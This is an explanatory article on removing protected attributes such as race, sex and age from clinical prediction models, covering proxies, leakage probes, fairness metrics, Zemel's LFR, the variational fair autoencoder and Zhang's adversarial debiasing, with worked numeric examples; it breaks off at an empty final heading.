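# Adversarial debiasing and fair representation learning for clinical data

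## Protected attributes, proxies and measures of fairness in medical prediction

Hospitals use statistical models to estimate, from a patient's record or scan, the chance of an outcome such as death, readmission or disease. Researchers call a characteristic such as race, sex or age a protected attribute when a prediction should not unfairly depend on it. Fair representation learning and adversarial debiasing are two overlapping families of methods for removing information about these attributes from a model, and researchers also use them to remove other information, such as which hospital treated the patient. In fair representation learning, a model recodes the patient's data to reveal as little as possible about the protected attribute, then predicts from the recoded data. In adversarial debiasing, developers train the predictor alongside a second model, the adversary, which learns to guess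 the attribute, and adjust the predictor so that the adversary fails.

Physicians were already debating the use of race in formulas much simpler than machine-learning models. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as an input, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026). Medical societies have removed it from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to do so for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fracture because they considered the loss of accuracy unfair to underserved patients. Even if race and ethnicity are removed from a machine-learning model's inputs, the model may use hundreds of other measurements that can reveal them.

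### How a clinical risk model is trained

In a typical example, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used data from 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital to predict admission from the emergency department (*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*). The patient data, X, included age, sex, vital signs, a triage score and the text of the main complaint. The recorded outcome, Y, was 1 if staff admitted the patient and 0 otherwise. A neural network turned X into a prediction, Ŷ, between 0 and 1.

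Training begins with arbitrary weights inside the network. For each small batch of visits, the software compares Ŷ with Y and computes a loss:

−[Y log Ŷ + (1 − Y) log(1 − Ŷ)]

The loss is large when the network gave a low probability to what actually happened. The software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches. Licoppe and colleagues trained on 70% of the visits and measured performance on the other 30%. The network can learn any pattern in X that lowers the average error, whether the pattern reflects a sign of illness or a habit of the hospital.

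The network computes intermediate lists of numbers between input and output. Each list is called a representation, Z, or an embedding. In this model, the network reduces 1,018 numbers describing the words of the complaint to 32 before combining them with the vital signs. Developers often reuse representations. For example, a team may train a large model on scans once and pass its embeddings to other teams, who use them to build their own predictors.

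### Why deleting the column is not enough

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, consider it naive to try to achieve fairness by deleting the protected attribute, A, from X, because other features correlate with A. They call this approach "fairness through unawareness".

Sex is an easy case to check by hand. *Creatinine-Based Formulae Poorly Match in the Classification of Hypofiltration or Hyperfiltration* gives averages and standard deviations for 929 boys and 1,046 girls aged about 16. The last column below is calculated from those figures, assuming each measurement follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

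| Measurement | Boys | Girls | Chance that a random boy has the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (µmol/L) | 74.8 ± 13.2 | 60.9 ± 7.6 | 82% |
| Uric acid (µmol/L) | 355 ± 60 | 262 ± 52 | 88% |
| Height (cm) | 178.8 ± 7.0 | 165.7 ± 6.2 | 92% |

A weighted sum of the two blood tests would rank the boy above the girl about 93% of the time, and adding height would raise this to about 98%. Both figures assume that the measurements vary independently within each sex. They probably do not, since the kidneys affect both creatinine and uric acid, so the real figures would be somewhat lower. The gap in creatinine also appears in adults. *The effects of aging on the renal function of a healthy population*, a study of 46,682 healthy people in Beijing, gives means of 78.4 for men and 58.5 for women.

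The probability in the last column, written as a fraction, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Performance Evaluation of Gradient Boosting Decision Tree for Prediction Models* (Okamoto and Yamazaki, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for predicting sex from 17 routine blood tests in 77,965 cases, with creatinine and uric acid contributing most.

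Race is harder to detect from any single measurement. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) compared 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Typical heart rates were 87 and 84, and typical pulse-oximeter readings of blood oxygen were 99% and 98%. A model using four vital signs together still distinguished the groups with an AUROC of 0.74. That is enough to shift predictions for one group on average, though too weak to identify an individual's race reliably. Developers cannot simply drop the vital signs, because intensive care depends on them.

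Removing race from a model's inputs does have some effect on its predictions. When Licoppe and colleagues trained a second network that included race, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.839, but the average predicted chance of admission rose by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and fell by 3.1 for Black and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. The other features had therefore not fully replaced race, and the AUROC did not reflect the difference.

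### Testing what a representation contains

To find out whether Z contains the protected attribute A, researchers train a probe, a separate model that learns to predict A from the finished representations. In *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, Liao and Voldman (2023) trained networks to predict death in hospital from intensive-care measurements alone, without sex, age or race. They then trained probes on the hidden layers. For the best of three network designs, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.851 for sex, 0.869 for age (above or below the median) and 0.810 for race. Models given the original measurements did only slightly better, at 0.857, 0.876 and 0.833, so training the networks to predict death had removed almost none of the demographic information.

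More recent work finds the same in images. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) covers tissue slides from 257,322 patients. Sex was the easiest attribute to recover, with an average AUROC across organs of 0.828, followed by age group at 0.733 and self-reported race at 0.662. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), probes for sex reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each sex) between 0.69 and 0.95 on one dataset, depending on which of four models produced the embeddings.

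Leakage is the information about A that a probe can still recover after an attempt to remove it, and it must be measured against a clear baseline. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of language-model representations of clinical text, uses test sets with equal numbers from each of five recorded race categories, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.2. It defines leakage by how far the probe's accuracy is from that value. It also adds a small neural network to the usual linear probe, which can miss information that a more flexible probe would find. Chance-level accuracy therefore shows only that this kind of probe failed to recover A. Even when a probe succeeds, the predictor may not rely on A. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, sex was the most strongly encoded attribute but contributed almost nothing to the predicted findings.

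### Proxies in the features and proxies in the label

"Proxy" has two meanings in this literature, and the two kinds of proxy need different remedies. A feature proxy is an input that reveals the protected attribute, A. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) distinguishes single features, such as a name on a CV, from combinations, such as a browsing history. Creatinine and uric acid are one such combination.

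A label proxy stands in for the outcome developers want to predict. For example, they may want to predict how ill patients are but train on what the health service spent on them. In *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) class this substitution as measurement bias. Admission can raise the same problem. In the Boston data, staff admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. If a developer treats these admission decisions as a measure of who needed a hospital bed, any inequality in the decisions becomes part of the target.

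Fair representation methods address features that act as proxies for the protected attribute A. They do not change the label Y, and a probe that tries to predict A from the representation cannot show that Y is the wrong quantity to predict.

### Why an attribute may be linked to an outcome

Some links between protected attributes and clinical data reflect real differences in disease. Lung tumours in patients of Asian ancestry often carry mutations in the EGFR gene, which guide the choice of drug. Chen and colleagues cite a frequency of 51.4% in a cohort of Asian patients, and suggest that a model that predicts these mutations may perform better with ancestry as an input. Leaving ancestry out of that model could lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

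Other links come from unequal care or recording. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of chest X-rays and sex. If doctors diagnose one sex later, the same disease will look more severe in that group's images. If they apply different standards when they label the images, Y will mean different things for men and women. Instruments can also contribute. Velichkovska and colleagues' models separated Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.72 when they used heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen readings from a pulse oximeter, and 0.60 when the oxygen readings came from an arterial line instead. This difference fits earlier evidence that skin colour affects oximeters.

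A link may also arise only from how researchers assembled the sample. Chen and colleagues describe The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large archive of tumour data, in which slides from the University of Chicago differed in stain intensity. Chicago was also the only site with a greater share of patients of African ancestry, so stain intensity became a clue to ancestry. If Chicago had also contributed more of the advanced cancers, the archive would have contained a link between ancestry and cancer stage that might not exist elsewhere.

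The distinction matters because a method that removes A from Z acts on statistical association, whatever its cause. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues that ordinary training is appropriate where the difference between groups is fair, for instance because it is biological, and that models should sometimes even use the sensitive information. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points out that one can always construct opposing causal accounts that fit the same dataset equally well. The data therefore cannot show whether a difference is fair, and someone who knows the disease and the clinic has to judge.

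### Fairness measures on one table of patients

In this invented example, a model gives each of 100 patients a predicted risk of either 60% or 10%, and doctors flag those at 60% for treatment. Prevalence, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 40% in group 1 and 20% in group 2.

| | Group 1 (50 patients) | Group 2 (50 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 60%, flagged | 30 patients, 18 ill | 10 patients, 6 ill |
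| Predicted risk 10%, not flagged | 20 patients, 2 ill | 40 patients, 4 ill |
| All | 20 ill, 30 well | 10 ill, 40 well |

**Calibration** means that, among patients in each group with predicted risk r, a share r have the outcome. The model here is perfectly calibrated because the observed rates in both groups match its predicted risks of 60% (18 of 30 and 6 of 10) and 10% (2 of 20 and 4 of 40).

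**AUROC** is the share of all pairs of one ill and one well patient in which the ill patient scores higher, with ties counted as half. Group 1 has 20 × 30 = 600 such pairs. The ill patient scores higher in 18 × 18 = 324 of them and the two tie in 252, so the AUROC is (324 + 126)/600 = 0.75. In group 2 it is (216 + 84)/400, also 0.75. For all 100 patients it is 0.79. The pooled figure is higher because many of the added pairs consist of an ill patient from group 1 and a well patient from group 2, which the difference in prevalence makes easy to rank.

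**Demographic parity** requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), where A is the protected attribute and Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the patient. The model flags 30 of 50 patients in group 1 (60%) and 10 of 50 in group 2 (20%), so it fails demographic parity.

**Equalized odds** requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 1 and y = 0. The true positive rates are 18/20 = 90% in group 1 and 6/10 = 60% in group 2. The false positive rates are 12/30 = 40% in group 1 and 4/40 = 10% in group 2. The model also fails this criterion, and it is four times as likely to miss an ill patient in group 2 as in group 1 (40% versus 10%).

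So the same predictions look fair on two measures and unfair on two others. A better model does not always remove the disagreement. In *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022) give an example with the same prevalences, in which a model that makes no mistakes flags 40% of one group and 20% of the other, and so violates demographic parity. They consider that measure suitable for loans or hiring but not for diseases whose prevalence depends on the protected attribute. For models that do make mistakes, *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing tool for clinical risk models, treats demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration as mutually incompatible under realistic conditions.

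### Hiding A while keeping what predicts Y

A fair representation Z should reveal nothing about A and keep the information in X that predicts Y. Either aim is easy to meet alone, since giving every patient the same values of Z hides A completely, and copying X into Z keeps everything that predicts Y. The aims conflict to the extent that the features that predict Y also reveal A. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, any prediction computed from Z alone satisfies demographic parity, even if the disease is twice as common in one group.

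Liao and Voldman divide Z into a sensitive part, meant to hold sex, age or race, and a remainder for clinical prediction. They score the sensitive part by how well it predicts the attribute, A, and the remainder by how well it predicts a standard measure of organ failure. A high score for the sensitive part shows that it contains A, but only a probe on the remainder can show whether A is absent from it.

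Removal can act at different points in the pipeline:

- On the data, before training. Developers drop or recode features that reveal A, or rebalance the sample so that A and Y are less closely linked.
- During training. They add an adversary or a penalty to the loss, so that the network learns to predict Y and hide A at the same time.
- On a finished representation. They leave the original network alone and transform its embeddings, which suits a hospital that receives embeddings from a model it cannot retrain.

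Developers can also adjust the predictions separately for each group, but this leaves the information in Z. In the medical-imaging studies that Ricci Lara and colleagues reviewed, attempts to reduce bias often improved results for the disadvantaged group but worsened them for another. Results rarely improved for every group or worsened for every group.

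## Zemel et al. 2013: hiding age in hospital-admission data

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced Learned Fair Representations (LFR), one of the earliest methods for recoding data to hide a protected attribute. They tested it on data about bank customers, census respondents and hospital patients. LFR built on a 2011 framework by Dwork, Zemel and others, in which people who are similar for the purpose at hand receive similar representations. That framework required a similarity measure to be supplied in advance and gave no procedure for recoding people outside the original data. LFR learns the recoding, and a limited form of the similarity measure, from examples.

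### An impartial party and a vendor

The method assumes two organisations. An impartial party, such as a regulator, holds the patient data X and the protected attribute A, and turns each patient's record into a representation Z. A vendor receives Z and trains a predictor on it to suit its own goals. If Z hides A well enough, the impartial party does not have to inspect the vendor's model, and several vendors can use the same Z for different predictions.

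Later work kept this arrangement. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) counts it as an advantage over methods that make only one set of decisions fair. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) calls the two organisations the data producer and the data user, and contrasts the arrangement with the usual one, in which everyone trusts the data user with A. The arrangement demands a lot of the recoding, because the vendor may apply any model to Z.

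### How LFR recodes a patient

LFR describes each patient by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes. A prototype v is an artificial patient record with a value for every feature in X. LFR learns these values during training. *Learning Fair Representation*, a set of seminar slides on the method, gives the number of prototypes, K, as 10, 20 or 30. More prototypes improved accuracy but worsened fairness.

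The software first measures the distance from a patient x to each prototype:

d(x, vₖ) = Σᵢ αᵢ(xᵢ − vₖᵢ)²

Each feature i has a learned weight αᵢ, so some features count for more than others. A function called the softmax then converts the distances into shares that add up to 1:

Mₖ = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

The nearest prototype gets the largest share. The list of shares (M₁, …, M_K) is the patient's representation, Z.

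Zemel and colleagues let the feature weights differ between the two groups. Their example is university admissions, where good grades in economics might predict success in one community, while excellence in sport might predict it in another. Because the weights depend on the group, the impartial party must know A for every new person it recodes.

### The loss, with two prototypes

Training minimises a loss with three terms:

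L = Az·Lz + Ax·Lx + Ay·Ly

The developers choose the weights Az, Ax and Ay, which are unrelated to the protected attribute A. The invented example below has four patients and one feature, a rescaled count of insurance claims. The prototypes lie at 0 and 2, and the feature weight is 1. Patient P, at 0.5, is at distance 0.25 from prototype 1 and 2.25 from prototype 2, which gives shares of 0.88 and 0.12.

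| Patient | Group | X | Y | Share in prototype 1 | Share in prototype 2 | Rebuilt X | Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Younger | 0.5 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Q | Younger | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| R | Older | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| S | Older | 1.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.63 |

**Lz** measures how far the groups differ in their average shares. For prototype 1, the average is 0.69 among younger patients and 0.31 among older ones, a gap of 0.38. The gap for prototype 2 is also 0.38, so Lz = 0.76.

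**Lx** measures how much of the original record is lost. The software rebuilds X as the average of the prototypes, weighted by the patient's shares, and adds up the squared errors. P and S are each off by 0.26, so Lx = 0.14.

**Ly** is the ordinary prediction loss from the previous section, summed over patients. Each prototype has a learned probability of the outcome, here 0.1 for prototype 1 and 0.7 for prototype 2. Ŷ is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the patient's shares. Ly comes to 1.67.

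The average Ŷ is 0.29 for younger patients and 0.51 for older ones. The gap, 0.23 when computed from the unrounded averages, equals the gap in average shares (0.38) times the difference between the prototypes' probabilities (0.6). If training drives Lz to zero, the gap in average predictions also disappears, even though the loss has no term for it.

The weights determine how much predictive accuracy the developers give up to hide age. Suppose the software moved both prototypes to X = 1. Every patient would then have shares of 0.5 and 0.5, Lz would be 0, and the best prediction would be 0.25 for everyone, giving Ly = 2.25. With Ay = 1, Ax = 0.01 and Az = 0.1, the total loss is 1.75 for the original prototypes and 2.25 for the merged ones, so training would favor the originals. With Az = 5, the totals are 5.48 and 2.25, so training would favor the merged prototypes, even though they can't distinguish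 between patients. Zemel and colleagues fixed Ax at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for Ay and Az, as well as Az = 0.

### The Heritage Health test

The hospital data came from the Heritage Health Prize, a competition that a Californian health maintenance organisation launched in April 2011 with a $3 million prize. Entrants had to predict from insurance claims how many days each patient would spend in hospital the following year. El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012) describe in *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* how they prepared the files, which covered 113,000 patients and almost 2.7 million claims. To protect privacy, they removed patients with rare or stigmatised conditions, who tended to be older and to stay longer in hospital.

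Zemel and colleagues simplified the task to predicting whether a patient would spend any days in hospital that year, and hid whether the patient was over 65. They used two other datasets for comparison.

| Data | Records | Features | Outcome Y | Protected attribute A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult income | 45,222 | 14 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
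| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | Any days in hospital | Age over 65 |

Zemel and colleagues' description of the hospital data differs from the released files in two ways. They report 147,473 patients, more than the files contain. The files record hospital days for two separate years, so the count probably includes many patients twice. The files also give age only in ten-year bands, with a top band of 80 and over, so a cut at 65 would split a band. If the team coded each band by its midpoint, "over 65" would mean 70 and over.

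They compared LFR with three other models:

- Ordinary logistic regression, with no attempt at fairness.
- Fair naive Bayes, which changes some of the training labels until both groups have the same share of positive outcomes.
- Regularised logistic regression, which adds a penalty for dependence between the predictions and A.

Zemel et al. measured discrimination as the difference between the groups' average predictions. They chose each method's settings on validation data using two separate rules, one that minimized discrimination and one that maximized accuracy minus discrimination.

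Zemel and colleagues report that LFR kept discrimination very low and accuracy fairly high under both rules and on all three datasets. Fair naive Bayes did well on the income data but much worse on the larger hospital data. The paper shows accuracy and discrimination only in bar charts, so readers can't tell exactly how much accuracy LFR lost on the hospital data.

Even exact figures would be little evidence of whether a model can predict hospital admission. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 15% of patients in the same data were admitted. A model that predicts "no admission" for everyone is therefore 85% accurate and has zero discrimination. No model could beat it under the rule that minimises discrimination, and it would score 0.85 under the other rule. In Louizos and colleagues' experiments, every classifier, including LFR, seemed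 to predict "no admission" for everyone. AUROC would have revealed the problem, because a constant prediction scores 0.5.

Zemel and colleagues also measured consistency, meaning how closely each person's prediction matches those of the most similar people in the data. LFR had the highest consistency on all three datasets, again shown in a chart. The printed formula for consistency contains an error, which Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) corrected in *iFair*. The formula subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions from each person's prediction, when it should compare them one by one. With ten neighbours and a prediction of 1 for everybody, it gives a consistency of 0.1 instead of 1. The software used to produce the chart may not have had this error.

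Lahoti and colleagues then compared LFR with their own method, which drops the parity goal and is designed only to preserve similarities between individuals. On small artificial datasets, their method did better than LFR on accuracy, consistency and equality of true positive rates, but worse on demographic parity. They concluded that LFR's loss combines too many aims that cannot be reconciled.

Zemel and colleagues tested reuse by a second vendor only on the income data. They removed age from X, trained LFR to predict income while hiding sex, and then used the shares to predict age with a linear model. Compared with a linear model trained on the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%. This supports sharing one representation, but the test covered only one extra task and a vendor that uses a linear model.

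Researchers still test methods on the Heritage Health data, but they often predict a different outcome. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) predicts a score for coexisting illnesses while protecting sex, and *FairContrast* (2025) predicts an index of ten-year mortality risk while protecting age, split into nine bands.

### Whether the representation forgets A

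Zemel and colleagues concluded from two results that LFR's representation had "essentially forgotten" the protected attribute. On the income data, the average share of any prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027, and they report similar results for the other datasets. They also trained a probe to predict the attribute from the shares, and its accuracy moved much of the way towards 0.5 on all three datasets. They present the probe results only as a chart.

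The figure of 0.0027 is strong evidence that LFR hides A well if the impartial party draws one prototype at random for each person, with the shares as probabilities, and tells the vendor only which prototype came up. When the average shares match, each prototype comes up equally often in both groups, so the vendor learns nothing about A from the draw. With gaps no larger than 0.0027, 30 prototypes and equal numbers of men and women, the vendor could guess a person's sex correctly at most 52% of the time.

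The guarantee does not cover the full list of shares, which Zemel and colleagues used in the reuse test. Suppose there are two prototypes and every younger patient has a share of 0.5 in prototype 1, while half of the older patients have a share of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The average is 0.5 in both groups, so Lz is zero, yet anyone who sees a patient's share can tell the patient's group. A vendor that flags patients whose share in prototype 1 exceeds 0.8 would also flag half of the older patients and none of the younger ones, so demographic parity would hold for average scores but fail for the yes-or-no decisions that doctors would act on.

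The probe could not have detected this kind of leakage because it was linear. It gave each person a score between 0 and 1, using a weighted sum of the shares. When the average shares match, both groups have the same average score, m, whatever weights the probe learns. The probe should output 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so its average error is 1 − m in the first and m in the second. With groups of equal size, the overall error and the accuracy are therefore always 0.5. The probe was largely measuring Lz again. Later erasers that equalise group averages also miss this kind of leakage.

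Louizos and colleagues tested LFR with 50 prototypes, using a random forest as the probe. A random forest combines many decision trees and can pick up non-linear patterns. It recovered information about A from LFR's representation of the income data, and it beat chance on the hospital data, where a linear probe did not. Neither probe found anything on the small credit dataset. LFR therefore leaks information about A on the two larger datasets, but the amount is hard to state because these results too appear only as charts.

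This matters for the two-party arrangement because, as *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns, users of a representation may recover the protected attribute if their models are more powerful than those used to hide it. LFR is available in AIF360, a software toolkit for reducing bias, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) repeats the method's original aim of removing any information that can identify the group. A developer who relies on that description should first test the representation with a non-linear probe.

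### The variational fair autoencoder

Swersky and Zemel, who had both worked on LFR, joined Louizos in designing a successor, the variational fair autoencoder. It drops the prototypes and represents each patient by a list of continuous numbers (50 for the hospital data). A network called the encoder takes X and A and produces an average and a spread for each number, which the software uses to draw Z at random. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds X from Z and A. Because the decoder receives A directly, Z does not need to carry it. Another part of the loss pulls every patient's Z towards the same bell-shaped distribution, regardless of group.

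This is not always enough. The model also trains Z to predict Y, and if Y is linked to A, information about A can return by that route. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy:

‖average of ψ(Z) in group 0 − average of ψ(Z) in group 1‖²

Here ψ turns Z into a long list of other quantities. If ψ(Z) were just Z, the penalty would compare only averages, as LFR does. If the list also contained squares, the penalty would detect the leak in the example above, because the average squared share is 0.25 for younger patients and 0.41 for older ones. Louizos and colleagues used 500 randomly chosen cosine functions to approximate a comparison of the whole distributions. The adversarial training of Zhang and colleagues (2018) instead uses a second network to find the differences.

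On the income data, LFR had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination, but the new model removed more of the information about A. Removing that information was harder on the hospital data, where the random forest still predicted A better than chance from the new model's representation, so comparing whole distributions reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

### Whether a hospital model should hide age

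Better removal does not settle whether age is the right thing to remove. Older people are generally more likely to need hospital care, but predictions from a representation that hides age completely must still satisfy demographic parity. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives the minimum cost of this. If the outcome has prevalence π₀ in one group and π₁ in the other, any predictor that satisfies demographic parity has error rates e₀ and e₁ such that

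e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

This is because a model that flags a share q of each group must be wrong for at least |π₀ − q| of one group and |π₁ − q| of the other, and these two numbers add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

Suppose a quarter of the Heritage patients are older, and that 24% of older patients and 12% of younger patients are admitted to hospital. The overall rate is then 15%, as in the real data. The two error rates must add up to at least 12 percentage points. If the average predicted risk is 15% in both groups, the model understates older patients' risk by 9 points on average and overstates younger patients' risk by 3, so it is no longer calibrated within either group.

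*Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) argues for accepting such errors. A model that perfectly reproduces past discrimination will satisfy fairness measures that depend on the recorded outcome, whereas demographic parity does not use that outcome. This argument would apply here if hospitals had admitted older patients more often for reasons unrelated to illness. Some of the difference may have arisen that way, but probably not most of it. Zemel and colleagues acknowledged that the outcome is often directly linked to the protected group, and listed a form of fairness that does not force equality or quotas as an open question.

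Whether to hide age also depends on what the prediction is for. The Heritage prize was meant to reduce avoidable hospital stays, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). If a health service used the model to choose patients for preventive care, hiding age would direct help away from older people who need it, so leaving age in would be better. If an insurer used the same model to set premiums, hiding age could protect older people from higher charges.

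## Zhang et al. 2018: training a predictor against an adversary

LFR and the variational fair autoencoder compare groups with a fixed formula, so they can miss differences that the formula does not measure. Adversarial debiasing replaces the formula with a second neural network, which keeps learning to tell the groups apart as the predictor changes. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) described a widely used version in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. They tested it on simulated data, word associations and census records, but not on patient data.

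### Two networks and two losses

The predictor turns the patient data X into a prediction Ŷ. Its loss, L_P, measures how far Ŷ is from the recorded outcome Y, as in ordinary training. The adversary predicts the protected attribute A from Ŷ, and its loss, L_A, is low when its predictions are accurate. The adversary receives the predictor's numerical output, not the final yes-or-no decision, because the software has to calculate how a small change in the predictor's weights would change L_A.

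In the earlier example of 100 patients, the model assigned a risk of 60% to 30 of the 50 patients in group 1 and 10 of the 50 in group 2, and a risk of 10% to everyone else. The adversary's best estimate of the chance that a patient belongs to group 1 is 75% for patients at 60% risk, since 30 of those 40 belong to it, and 33% for patients at 10% risk. These estimates give an average log loss of 0.607. Without any information, the adversary could only estimate 50% for everyone, for a loss of 0.693. Debiasing aims to raise L_A from 0.607 to 0.693 while keeping L_P low.

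At each step, the software shifts the adversary's weights in the direction that lowers L_A. It shifts the predictor's weights, W, in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h g − αh

Here g is the gradient of L_P and h is the gradient of L_A, both with respect to W. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so moving against g improves the predictions. Because the rule subtracts αh, the step also moves W towards a higher adversary loss, and the weight α sets how strongly. The projection, proj_h g, is the part of g that lies along h:

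proj_h g = (g·h / h·h) h

### Why the rule includes a projection

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (2, 2), h = (1, 0), α = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1. The projection of g onto h is then (2, 0). The table shows the approximate effect of one step under three rules.

| Rule | Value | Change in W | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: g | (2, 2) | (−0.20, −0.20) | −0.80 | −0.20 |
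| No projection: g − αh | (1.5, 2) | (−0.15, −0.20) | −0.70 | −0.15 |
| Full rule: g − proj_h g − αh | (−0.5, 2) | (+0.05, −0.20) | −0.30 | +0.05 |

In ordinary training, the step that improves the predictions also makes A easier to guess. Subtracting αh alone weakens this effect but does not reverse it. The projection removes the part of g that affects the adversary's loss, so αh can raise that loss however small α is. The predictor learns more slowly, however, with L_P falling by 0.30 instead of 0.80. Zhang and colleagues keep the αh term because, with the projection alone, random variation between batches would probably help the adversary.

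A larger α would also work without the projection. In this example any value above 2 would be enough, but that threshold equals g·h / h·h, which changes at every step. The projection in effect recalculates the threshold each time.

The rule also removes the component of g along h when that component is useful. If g were (−2, 2), an ordinary step would lower L_P by 0.80 and raise L_A by 0.20, both desirable. The full rule would lower L_P by only 0.50 and raise L_A by only 0.05.

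### The adversary's inputs determine the fairness measure

For demographic parity, the adversary receives only Ŷ. If the best possible adversary learns nothing about A from Ŷ, then Ŷ has the same distribution in every group.

For equalized odds, the adversary receives both Ŷ and Y. It can always use any link between A and Y, so the predictor can raise L_A only by removing the information about A that Ŷ adds to Y. In the example, 20 of the 30 ill patients belong to group 1, so knowing only Y, the adversary would give an ill patient a 67% chance of being in group 1. Adding Ŷ changes this to 75% for ill patients the model flagged (18 of 24) and 33% for those it missed (2 of 6). Training would push the predictor to remove that difference. A perfect predictor would meet equalized odds because its Ŷ would add nothing to Y, but it would violate demographic parity because it would flag 40% of one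 group and 20% of the other.

Developers who want to equalise only the true positive rates can train the adversary on patients with Y = 1 alone.

The simulated test shows how a predictor can achieve demographic parity. Zhang and colleagues gave a logistic regression two inputs: A, coded 0 or 1, and a measurement that was higher on average when A was 1. Ordinary training produced a score of roughly 0.7 × measurement + 0.7 × A. Adversarial training produced 0.6 × measurement − 0.6 × A + 0.6. The debiased model subtracts the average difference between the groups, so it compares each person with their own group. This requires A at prediction time. Zhang and colleagues do not strictly require A as an input, but without it this model could reach demographic parity only by ignoring the measurement.

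### Earlier methods that attack the representation

Gradient reversal, a simpler way to train against an adversary, comes from research on models that must work on data from a new source. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) uses labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from another. A medical equivalent would be scans from two hospitals when only one has recorded the diagnoses. The network computes a representation Z, from which one branch predicts the label and another predicts the source.

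They inserted a gradient reversal layer between Z and the branch that guesses the source. The layer passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), which described the layer earlier, used −λ, where λ is an adjustable weight. With this layer, standard software that only minimizes losses trains the branch to guess the source and the rest of the network to make guessing harder. The layers that compute Z move against g − λh, which is Zhang and colleagues' rule without the projection.

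The method is based on a theorem that puts an upper limit on a classifier's error on the new source. The limit depends on three things: the classifier's error on the old source, how easily a classifier can tell the two sources apart, and how well the best single classifier could do on both. Adversarial training reduces only the second. If the same image features mean different things in two hospitals, hiding which hospital an image came from will not produce a good shared model.

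In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey applied the idea to fairness. They trained four networks: an encoder that computes Z, a decoder that rebuilds X from Z, a predictor of Y, and an adversary that predicts A from Z. In one test, they predicted readmission from about 100,000 US hospital records while hiding race, coded as Caucasian or not. They tried 100 random settings each for their method and LFR on five splits of the data, and scored each model by accuracy minus t times the difference in positive predictions between groups. Their method had the higher average score for every t from 0 to 3, and the advantage was statistically significant up to about t = 2.

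These earlier methods give the adversary the representation Z, whereas Zhang and colleagues give it the prediction Ŷ. Suppose Z consists of the patient's sex and a risk score unrelated to sex, and the predictor uses only the risk score. An adversary that receives Ŷ cannot infer sex from it, and the predictions satisfy demographic parity. But a second team that receives Z can read off every patient's sex. Training against an adversary that sees only Ŷ can therefore make only one set of predictions fair. If Z contains no information about A, every prediction computed from Z satisfies demographic parity. This guarantee is stronger, but it may force the encoder to discard useful information that the original predictor was not using unfairly.

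The name "adversarial debiasing" now covers both designs. Critical Data's *Adversarial Debiasing (M04) API* credits Zhang and colleagues but trains the adversary on a representation, using gradient reversal. When a team reports using adversarial debiasing, readers have to check what input the adversary received.

### The income experiment

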